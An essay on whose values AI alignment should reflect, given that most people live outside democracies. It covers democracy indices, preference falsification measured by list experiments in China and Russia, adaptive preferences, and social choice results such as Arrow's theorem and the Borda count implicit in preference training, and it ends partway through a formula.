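# Aligning AI with human values when most people do not live in democracies

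## How many people live without democracy, and why it matters for AI

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system behave as some person or group intends, or according to some set of principles. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions or which principles count. People who want AI to reflect more than its developer's intentions usually say that it should follow human values. To find out what those values are, they usually propose democratic methods, such as surveying the public, convening a citizens' assembly, putting principles to a vote, or letting elected governments write the rules. Most of the world's people cannot rely on such methods. By one leading measure, 74% of them lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, where they cannot count on a fair election to remove a government and where saying what they think can be dangerous. Some of those states have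 their own AI developers.

The 74% figure needs scrutiny before any argument relies on it, because it depends on expert judgement, on where the cut-off is set on a scale and, most of all, on how India is classified.

### Where values enter an AI system

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. It can then continue a text in almost any style and from almost any point of view. Developers narrow this range in a second stage, called post-training. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. In another method, the developer writes principles (be honest, do not help with violence, give more than one side of a political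 dispute) and has a model grade or revise answers against them. Developers often combine the two methods.

Either way, people make the choices, whether by hiring raters and writing their instructions or by drafting the principles. Raters will disagree about, say, whether an assistant should help write a satire of a head of state, but the developer still needs one rule for the assistant to follow. Turning many people's values or preferences into one ranking, rule or pattern of behaviour is called aggregation.

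An invented example shows why it matters who takes part. Suppose 70% of people in democracies and 40% of people in autocracies want the assistant to write the satire. A developer who polls only democracies finds 70% support. If the developer weights the two groups by their actual shares of the world's population, 26% and 74%, support falls to about 48%, which is less than a majority. If support were 70% in both groups, leaving out people in autocracies would not change the result, although they might still object that nobody asked them.

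### How the 74% comes about

The figure comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project run from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 and divides them as follows.

| Type of regime | Countries | Share of world population | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | 2.3 billion |
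| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | 3.8 billion |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | 0.6 billion |

Twenty years earlier the world's population was split evenly between autocracies and democracies.

The four categories go back to Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*. They followed the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom elections make rulers accountable only where people can also organise, speak and get information from independent sources. In their scheme a country has to pass three tests to count as a democracy:

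- Its elections must be multiparty in practice, which means a score above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.
- They must also be free and fair, again with a score above 2, so that irregularities did not affect the outcome.
- Its score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index must be higher than 0.5. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators, among them indicators of suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression.

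A democracy counts as liberal if it also meets standards for access to justice, transparent law enforcement and checks on the executive. A country that fails the democracy tests is an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections for both its chief executive and its legislature, even if those elections are badly run. Russia is in this category. If either election is missing or has no real competition, as in China, the country is a closed autocracy.

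Experts supply most of the underlying scores. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, V-Dem draws on more than 4,000 experts, with an average of 38 for each country and five for each topic. They are mostly academics, journalists and members of civil society, and many live in or come from the country they rate. They also rate imaginary countries, so that a statistical model can adjust for how strict or lenient each expert is. The model then produces a best estimate with a range around it.

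Where that range crosses the line between democracy and autocracy, V-Dem places the country in a "grey zone". Thirteen of the 87 democracies could be autocracies, and eight of the 92 autocracies could be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Lührmann and colleagues grant that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary. In one edition of the data, Zambia scored 0.49 for a decade and counted as an autocracy, then rose just above 0.5 and became a democracy with hardly any change in its institutions. They also found that their scheme classifies countries with manipulated elections as autocracies more often than the older datasets they compared it with. They regard this as a strength, since so many modern autocracies hold elections for show, but it means V-Dem's count of autocracies will tend to be high.

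### How much of the 74% survives

India's classification affects the headline figure more than any other country's. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) puts India's population at 1.4 billion and notes that another dataset, the Lexical Index, still classifies it as a democracy. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, counting India as a democracy lowers the headline figure by 17 points, to 57%. Indonesia (274 million people) and Mexico (127 million) are the two large countries among the autocracies in the grey zone. Counting them as democracies too lowers the figure by another five points, to about 52%. Using Nord and colleagues' figure of nearly 1.5 billion for India's population lowers it by one more point, which still leaves just over half.

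Only one of these two adjustments is within V-Dem's own margin of error, which allows Indonesia and Mexico to be counted as democracies but not India. Nord and colleagues place India squarely among the electoral autocracies, so anyone who counts it as a democracy is rejecting V-Dem's method or its experts' judgement. Other countries in the grey zone, including Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia, are classed as democracies but might be autocracies. Counting all of these as autocracies would add roughly four percentage points to the 74%.

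Other organisations' counts help in judging which adjustment is reasonable. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the Economist Group, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10. Its press release, in WBOC's *EIU Democracy Index 2025*, puts 6.6% of people in full democracies, 38.4% in flawed democracies, 15.7% in hybrid regimes and 39.2% in authoritarian ones. That makes 55% outside democracy, or 39% if only authoritarian regimes are counted. Most of the difference from V-Dem's figure comes from India, which EIU has long rated a flawed democracy. India lost 0.33 points in 2025, one of the year's larger falls, but it is not among the seven countries that changed category in EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). The rest of the difference comes from smaller disagreements over countries such as Thailand and Singapore, which EIU rates as flawed democracies and V-Dem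 as electoral autocracies.

Freedom House, an American organisation, uses a different measure and gets a bleaker result. Its report *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) awards each country up to 100 points, 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Only 21% of people live in Free countries, down from 46% in 2005, according to HeraldNet's article on the findings, *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026). The other 79% do not all live in autocracies, because Partly Free countries have at least some working democratic institutions. India's large population again has a strong effect on the figure. Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free in 2020, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The share of countries rated Free barely changed over the same twenty years, from 46% to 45%.

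India's government rejects these ratings. In 2021 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the raters as self-appointed custodians. A year later Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, economists at the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, argued that the indices rest on the opinions of a few unnamed experts who answer subjective questions, and that some of the results are hard to believe. For example, India is rated Partly Free, the same rating it had during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government jailed its opponents and censored the press.

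The complaint about subjectivity has some force, since V-Dem's experts are anonymous and Our World in Data lists the element of judgement among the classification's shortcomings. But V-Dem publishes its data down to the individual rater. Its tests for bias found only one consistent pattern, that experts judge their own country more harshly than outsiders do, and its statistical model accounts for this. Our World in Data also notes that even the indices that still classify India as a democracy show a decline. They differ on whether the decline is large enough to change the country's category, and reasonable people could decide either way. It seems safe to say that more than half of humanity lives outside democracy. "Three quarters" is also defensible, but it depends on counting India as a non-democracy.

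### A line that moves

Countries also move between the categories of liberal and electoral democracy. In the V-Dem Institute's 2026 report, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years and became an electoral democracy. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The score fell because checks on the president weakened and the press and civil liberties came under pressure. Largely because of the US reclassification, the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies dropped from 82% to 42%.

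Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a borderline case that might still belong in the higher category. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so the 2025 score includes no new rating of American elections. The next will follow the midterms of November 2026. The other indices show a smaller change, and none of them classifies the country as an autocracy. EIU has rated it a flawed democracy since 2016, and Freedom House still rates it Free, though its score fell three points to 81.

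The group of countries that count as democracies changes from year to year, which complicates any plan for democracies to work out values for AI first and include everyone else later. Mexico left the group in 2024 by V-Dem's count. Nigeria joined in 2025, while Albania and Zambia dropped out, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. A scheme that gave people a say according to their country's regime type would have to reclassify countries every March, when the new data come out.

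### Voting, speaking and valuing

The 74% figure has different implications for whether people can vote, whether they can speak freely, and whether their values differ from those of people in democracies. Discussions of AI and democracy often treat these three questions as one.

It bears most directly on voting, and even there it covers two different situations. The 28% of people in closed autocracies have no competitive elections for the chief executive, the legislature or both. The 46% in electoral autocracies vote in multiparty elections, but these are unfair or the freedoms that would make them meaningful are too weak. Some people in democracies cannot vote either. Children cannot, and V-Dem's data classify Switzerland as a liberal democracy from 1849, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

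Freedom of speech varies widely among countries that are not democracies. V-Dem puts India, Hungary and Russia in the same category for 2025, yet Freedom House gives them 62, 65 and 12 points out of 100. A researcher who asks people what they want from an AI system can expect franker answers to many questions in India than in Russia, or in China, which has 9 points. Democracies are affected too. Nord and colleagues find that self-censorship in the media has grown over the past decade in 39 countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. For anyone who gathers values by survey, freedom of speech probably matters more than whether a country is a democracy. An unfair election does not by itself stop people from answering a questionnaire honestly, but fear can lead them to state a preference they do not hold, which social scientists call preference falsification.

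The 74% figure does not show whether values differ between democracies and autocracies. V-Dem's experts rate institutions and freedoms, not what residents think about honesty, religion, family or fairness. Classifying a country as an autocracy therefore isn't evidence that its people hold autocratic values, or that they are democrats who can't say so. When Mexico's classification changed in 2024, some 127 million people moved from one category to the other, and there is no reason to think their views of right and wrong changed too.

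## What a person's values are when speech is not free

Researchers can find out whether values differ between democracies and autocracies only by asking people or by watching what they do. Both are harder where people can lose their jobs or their liberty for an unwelcome answer. Under any government, researchers first have to decide what they mean by "values". The word can mean several things, and people who try to align AI with values often don't say which they have in mind. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define the term. The papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, which can reduce a complicated value to a choice between two answers.

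### What a developer could collect

The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system serving one person could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The same distinctions help when a developer wants to collect and combine any of these from millions of people. People need a different kind of freedom for each of the six to be observable.

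People's statements about what they want are the easiest evidence of their values to collect. Gabriel separates the literal instruction from the intention behind it, because the two can differ. King Midas got what he asked for, but not what he intended, when everything he touched turned to gold. Even when people's intentions are clear, they may be misinformed or want to harm someone. To collect honest statements, a researcher needs people who can answer without risking punishment and who believe that they can. Respondents who think an independent interviewer works for the government will give the same answers they would give the government.

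Economists often prefer to infer what people want from what they choose, which is what Gabriel means by revealed preferences. The data are plentiful, since every click leaves a record. But a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or showing what they value, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out. Any behaviour also fits many different sets of wants, and it gives evidence only about options that people really have. Both problems are worse in an autocracy, because choices show what people want only if people have real options and some privacy. A person who has never had access to a free newspaper can't show by their behaviour whether they would read one. If someone never asks a chatbot about a banned protest, they may have no interest in it, or they may assume that the police read the logs.

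Surveys and clicks mostly record first reactions, whereas a citizens' assembly is meant to record the judgements people reach after hearing evidence and arguing with each other. These judgements come closer to what Gabriel calls values, which are beliefs about what is good or right and can differ from what a person wants. Of the methods that involve real people, assemblies need the most freedom. Participants hear each other speak, so they don't have the anonymity that a questionnaire can offer. The organisers must also be free to present evidence that the government dislikes and to invite its critics.

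Informed preferences are what people would want if they had the facts and reasoned well. They leave out mistakes caused by ignorance, but nobody can observe them directly, so someone has to decide how to correct people's actual preferences. A well-informed person who reasons flawlessly may also still want to hurt others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined a very powerful AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In principle, people would not need to speak freely, because the AI would correct for the effects of fear and censorship on their opinions. But nobody can carry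 out the extrapolation, so nobody can check it, and somebody would have to decide what counts as knowing more. Yudkowsky saw that the result might look strange to the people it came from, and he used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain it to them.

Identifying people's interests requires the least freedom of speech. Gabriel uses the word for what is objectively good for a person, such as health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships. A doctor can see that a child is malnourished even if the parents can't speak freely, although someone must still be free to collect and publish the figures. Aligning AI with interests is therefore attractive where people can't speak openly, but it also suits rulers, who often claim to know what is good for their people. Someone has to decide how much autonomy to trade for security, and people who can't speak freely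 can't object to the decision. Gabriel adds that an action can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as when theft benefits the thief.

### Two citizens who praise censorship

Two hypothetical citizens of the same autocracy, Mara and Tomas, both tell an interviewer that the government is right to censor the news. Mara thinks censorship is wrong but is afraid to say so. Tomas means what he says. He has only ever seen censored news, and he believes that an open press would bring chaos.

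Mara is doing what the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification, an idea he developed in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh the outcome they want, the rewards or punishments their words will bring, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. Since one person's words rarely affect the outcome, people in a repressive state have to decide whether honesty is worth the punishment. Mara hides her preference because, for her, the punishment outweighs the satisfaction of being honest.

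Tomas may have an adaptive preference, a sincere one that he holds because he has had few options or little information. The philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he described how people adjust their preferences without noticing, unlike when they deliberately decide to want less. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes on this point, observed that people with little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described meeting malnourished women in a southern Indian village without reliable clean water, who had apparently felt no anger about their conditions until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better. She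 concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of justice, and proposed judging a society by what each person is able to do and be.

Mara would oppose censorship if she could answer anonymously, but Tomas would still support it. He might change his mind after a few years of reading an open press. But some people who have lived with a free press for years still prefer censorship, so a sincere answer like his isn't proof of adaptation.

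People can also get used to censorship. Zirui Yang tested this in two survey experiments in China, summarised in PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*. Respondents who learned that the authorities also remove non-political material became more supportive of censorship. Falsification can also lead to adaptation. Kuran argues that when enough people hide a view, the arguments for it drop out of public life, and younger people never hear them. Mara's silence is part of the reason Tomas has never met anyone who disagrees with him.

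### How a list experiment works

To find out how many people are in Mara's position, researchers need a way for them to answer without exposing themselves. The most common one is the list experiment:

1. The researchers divide their respondents into two groups at random.
2. People in the control group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones.
3. People in the treatment group see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". They too give only a number.
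4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

Because chance decides who is in which group, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who agree with each harmless statement and q is the share who agree with the sensitive one, then:

treatment average − control average = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + q) − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) = q

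In a made-up example, the control group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the treatment group agrees with 2.25. The difference is 0.65, so about 65% of people support the president. If 85% say they do when an interviewer asks directly, the researchers conclude that about 20% of the population overstates its support.

The subtraction works only if people count honestly and if the extra statement doesn't change how they count the other three. The list can also fail to protect them, because someone who agrees with nothing on the longer list has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support the president. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that appeal to different people, so that almost everyone agrees with at least one.

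The method is also imprecise. If the counts in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with less than two if all 2,000 people were asked directly. The result also describes only the group. It can show that many people share Mara's fear but can't identify her as one of them, so it can't supply the individual rankings that many voting rules need.

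### China

An early test in China found very little falsification. Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in face-to-face interviews with a nationally representative sample in 2012–13, and it produced an estimate of trust in the central government only four points below the direct answers. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) compares these results with its own. The list may not have protected respondents much, though, because it included things that other people could check, such as going to a sports match every week, and interviewers in such surveys have seen respondents count the items on their fingers.

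Online surveys have found much larger gaps. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), Robinson and Tannenberg ran four list experiments on common measures of support for the government and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from the version published a year later. The gap may be smaller in the whole population, because the respondents were younger, richer and better educated than average, and self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger people.

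Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China had removed its presidential term limit. They weighted the answers to match adult internet users. Respondents in the control condition said how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. The other respondents saw the same list with either the central or the local government added. A separate list experiment covered the term limit.

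The largest samples come from two online surveys in June and November 2020. Each had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas to match the census by age, gender, income and province. Respondents overstated their support by more than 25 points on average.

| Survey in China | Statement | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
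| | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | about 37% |
| Online surveys, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% |
| | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

These figures show that falsification varies with the question. People overstated their trust in local government by about five points and their support for removing the term limit by almost 23. The figures don't establish that falsification is growing, because the samples, questions and interview methods also changed from year to year.

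Some of the gap may come from social pressure rather than fear. Nicholson and Huang also measured how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People who do this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that distrusting it also breaks a social norm. People in democracies hide unpopular opinions for similar reasons, although they have less reason to fear the police.

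In the 2020 surveys, ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but about 20 points less likely to in the list experiment. Falsification would therefore mislead a developer who relied on the direct answers about who supports the government, as well as how many people do.

### Russia, and a problem with the method

Russians seemed more candid. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments from early 2015 to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the share who said so when asked directly. They concluded that most of his popularity was genuine.

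The same four political scientists repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* they report that, on a simple reading, the new lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points lower than the polls suggested. But they had also run placebo tests using people about whom Russians have little reason to lie, including Fidel Castro. Asked directly, 60% of respondents expressed support for Castro, and the list estimate was nine points lower, according to the team's memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

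Fear of the Russian state can't easily explain why people hide their opinion of Castro. The list format itself seems to lower the count, perhaps because people are less careful with a longer list. If it lowered Putin's figure by the same nine points, falsification would account for between one and eleven points.

This weakens the Chinese results too, since some of those gaps may come from the same effect. There may also be an error in the other direction, because someone who thinks the state is watching an online survey may give a safe answer even on a list, which would make the estimate of support too high. Without knowing the size of either error, we can't treat a list estimate as the true level of support.

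### Who sent the interviewer?

Another method uses a question from the end of each Afrobarometer survey interview, which asks people who they think sent the interviewer. Interviewers say they work for an independent organisation, but many respondents don't believe them. *The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) compares the answers of people who suspected the government had sent the interviewer with the answers of those who did not, using more than 140,000 interviews from 36 African countries.

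In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who thought the survey was independent. In Ghana, which was far more democratic, the two groups were only four points apart. Tannenberg found the same pattern across Africa after allowing for age, education, poverty and other differences. The gap was widest in the least democratic countries and disappeared in those that scored above 0.8 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. Kenya had no gap in 2003 or 2005, but a 12-point gap appeared after the violence that followed the 2007 election.

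*The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) later confirmed the pattern with more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries. There are exceptions, however. In Sudan, people who suspected that the government was behind the survey were less likely to say that they trusted the president. In a comparison covering eight African countries, their answers did not differ systematically from those of people who thought the survey was independent. Suspicion is also not random, so the two groups may differ in ways that the statistics don't capture. The method also cannot measure the total amount of falsification, because people who believe that a survey is independent may still answer cautiously.

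Suspicion of the government made no difference to people's answers about whether they trusted their neighbours or relatives, except in one of the earlier and smaller rounds of the survey. This is the most useful result for collecting values for an AI system, because it means people in most countries can probably answer non-political questions honestly, such as how an assistant should talk to a child or whether it should tell a white lie. Questions about whether it should criticise the president are much less safe, and governments differ in what else they treat as political.

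### How much of the support is sincere

After correction, majorities in China still support the government on most of these measures. Apart from the term-limit estimate, the lowest is just over 50%. Nicholson and Huang regard the term-limit result as evidence that the rest of the support is largely genuine, because the same respondents withheld support for that change when they could do so privately but still expressed trust in the central government. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that a majority opposed the change, but it is hard to see why people who felt free enough to reject it on one list would be too afraid to admit distrust on another.

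Sincere support for a leader can still depend on other people falsifying theirs. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four surveys in Russia in which some respondents were given information that changed how popular they thought Putin was. This changed their own support for him, and where support fell, the change seems to have been sincere. Fear may therefore influence even people who aren't afraid, because frightened people raise the president's ratings, the news reports those ratings, and others come to like him more because he seems popular.

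Sincere support may also depend on what people have had the chance to read. In a field experiment with university students in Beijing, free access to the uncensored internet had very little effect by itself because the students rarely used it to read politically sensitive news. When researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. A list experiment beforehand would have correctly recorded their earlier views as sincere.

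### What people mean by democracy

Large majorities in most countries, including most autocracies, tell interviewers that they want democracy. If these answers are taken at face value, people in democracies and autocracies seem to have similar values on the point where their governments differ most.

Fear probably lowers the share of people who tell surveys that they prefer democracy. Tannenberg found that, in the more autocratic African countries, people who thought the government was running the survey were less likely to call democracy preferable to other systems. He concluded that surveys there are likely to underestimate demand for democracy.

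The figure may also be too high. *Democracy Misunderstood* (2019), by Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel, uses the World Values Survey, which asks people which features are essential to democracy. Some of the options are liberal, such as free elections, civil rights that protect people from the state, and equal rights for women. Others are authoritarian, such as the army taking over when the government is incompetent, religious authorities interpreting the laws, and people obeying their rulers. In many autocracies, a large share of those who say they want democracy consider authoritarian features essential to it. Kirsch and Welzel argue that these people's support for democracy amounts to support for authoritarian rule, which helps explain how autocracies survive in countries where almost everyone claims to favour democracy.

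To say that people have "misunderstood" democracy is to assume that the liberal definition is correct. Someone who believes that good citizens obey a wise ruler may have learned that "democracy" means this, or may know the liberal meaning and reject it. In either case, a developer who asked whether AI should support democracy would get wide agreement and learn little from it. The developer could learn more by describing a situation, such as a user who wants help with a letter accusing a minister of corruption, and asking what the assistant should do.

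### Correcting people's answers

If researchers know that fear has distorted survey answers, they can adjust the totals. In Mara's case this seems respectful, because it counts a view that the government has made dangerous to express. But it also carries a risk she didn't choose. Tannenberg notes that people may worry about the authorities tracing unwelcome opinions to a village or neighbourhood, and an estimate that a particular district is secretly hostile could bring trouble to everyone who lives there.

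Correcting Tomas's answer is harder to justify. He said what he thinks, so anyone who changes it is replacing his judgement with their own. The philosopher Serene Khader discusses this problem, mainly in the context of development work, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She accepts that some preferences formed in bad conditions are bad for the people who hold them. But she denies that such people have lost the ability to decide for themselves, and warns that outsiders often mistake a sensible compromise for a damaged preference. For example, a woman who puts up with an unfair arrangement at home may be protecting something she needs more.

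Khader's test is whether people would change the preference after thinking it over and living in better conditions. Anyone who suspects that a person's preference has adapted to bad conditions therefore has reason to talk to them and widen their options, while leaving the decision to them. For Tomas, that would mean access to an open press and another interview later. His government prevents this, so a developer has only the answer he gave and a guess about the one he might give in a freer country.

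There are two further reasons to be wary of the guess. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that culture and society shape everyone's values and that values change with experience. People in democracies also adapt to advertising, local custom and their parents' views. A developer who corrected only the answers from autocracies would treat everyone else's values as though nothing had shaped them. The correction would also assume, as censors do, that Tomas can't judge for himself what is good for him.

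A developer does not have to do everything Tomas wants, however. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as the final standard. A discriminatory policy can be unjust even if it is popular. Gabriel similarly argues that simply counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. Tomas's preference is of this kind, because censorship limits what Mara can read too. A developer could give it less weight for that reason, but would have to do the same for someone in Denmark who wanted to ban a newspaper. The developer would not need to decide whether Tomas's opinions are really his own to apply this rule.

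## How values can be combined, and how weights change the result

A developer with an honest ranking from every person on Earth would still have to combine those rankings into one way for the AI to behave. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining rankings like these.

Take an assistant whose users sometimes ask for help writing an attack on a government's record. Under policy X it writes the text. Under policy Y it declines. Under policy Z it writes the text but adds the government's side. Suppose the world's people fall into three blocs, each named here after its favourite policy:

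- The X bloc, 20% of people, ranks X > Y > Z. Its members want the text, and would rather have an open refusal than a diluted version.
- The Y bloc, 45%, ranks Y > Z > X.
- The Z bloc, 35%, ranks Z > X > Y.

Each of these rankings makes sense, but the majority preferences are circular, with 55% of people preferring X to Y, 65% preferring Y to Z, and 80% preferring Z to X. Whichever policy the developer picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. Theorists call this a majority cycle, and the usual voting rules resolve it in different ways.

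| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices | Y, with 45% |
| Instant runoff | Drops the policy with the fewest first choices and counts again | Y, by 65% to 35% |
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, then averages | Z, with 1.15 against 1.10 for Y and 0.75 for X |
| Copeland | Counts how many majority contests each policy wins | A three-way tie |

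*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting rules pick three different winners.

### What the theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. He wanted one that met four conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
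- It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third. This condition has the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the second condition in the example. The Borda count avoids cycles but fails the fourth, because the order of Y and Z can depend on where people rank X.

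Conitzer and colleagues treat this as a reason to relax the independence condition, which leaves many usable rules. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, is more pessimistic. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, so two companies could hire raters with identical views and still produce different models. He wants developers to publish the rule they use. That seems right, and it would be useful even without Arrow's theorem, because nobody can audit a vote without knowing how the votes were counted.

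Mishra also argues that no model trained on ratings can be aligned with everybody. He relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule for choosing outcomes can always give even two people control over their own private matters and also respect every unanimous preference. Sen's example involves a prude, another man and a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the other man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse.

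The theorem is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Mishra's. The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If an assistant lets each user decide what it says to that user, it can respect private choices, but it will sometimes pass over an arrangement that everyone would have preferred. Mishra's recommendation to build models for particular groups of users is a step toward such an assistant.

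Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the other famous result in the 1970s. They showed that a voting rule will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences if it accepts any rankings, picks a single winner without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and isn't a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't show how often the opportunity arises, or that voters will notice it.

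Some rules avoid this problem by limiting what people can disagree about. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer takes the average, the third person can pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to his own view, by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether he reports 3 or 0. Using the median works when the options lie on one scale and each person wants the result as near as possible to one point on it, but X, Y and Z can't be arranged that way.

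### Training on ratings is already a vote

Developers who train a model on human ratings may not think of themselves as holding an election. In the method described earlier, the model that predicts raters' choices does so by giving each answer a score. The usual formula predicts that the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b will be

1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

If the raters all agreed apart from random slips, the scores would recover their shared view. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the scores combine their preferences by Borda count.

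When the scores fit the data as well as they can, each answer's predicted win rate against the other answers equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they actually win, which is the Borda order. In the example, Z beats a randomly chosen rival 57.5% of the time, Y 55% and X 37.5%, which are the earlier Borda scores divided by two. A developer who trained on these people's comparisons would get Z without having chosen a voting rule.

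Small technical decisions can change which voting rule is used. Many developers record only which answer in each pair the majority preferred and discard the size of the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. In the example, all three policies would then get the same score, and the assistant would keep behaving as it did before this stage of training.

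Some experimental evidence suggests that such decisions matter in practice. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven fairly small models. Raters of the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Training on every rating reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Part of that gain may come from having about three times as many ratings. Whose ratings the team used also mattered, though less. Models trained on feedback from liberal, white or female raters did 3 to 5 percentage points better on the team's measures than those trained on feedback from conservative, Black or male raters. All the raters lived in democracies, so the experiment can't show how large the differences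 would be across regimes.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the Borda count's winner. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of Z to the list, and people are evenly split between the two wordings. Y now beats a random rival 58% of the time, while each version of Z does so only 55% of the time, so Y wins even though nobody has changed their mind or lied. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so whoever generates the answers for raters to compare has some power over the result.

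The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, and real systems have neither. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when one set of parameters has to score every answer, training can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, but the poorer users need the information badly. A chatbot trained on comparisons learns to omit the grant, although mentioning it would do more good in total.

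More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by dividing the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve by the average that a training method actually achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

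(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

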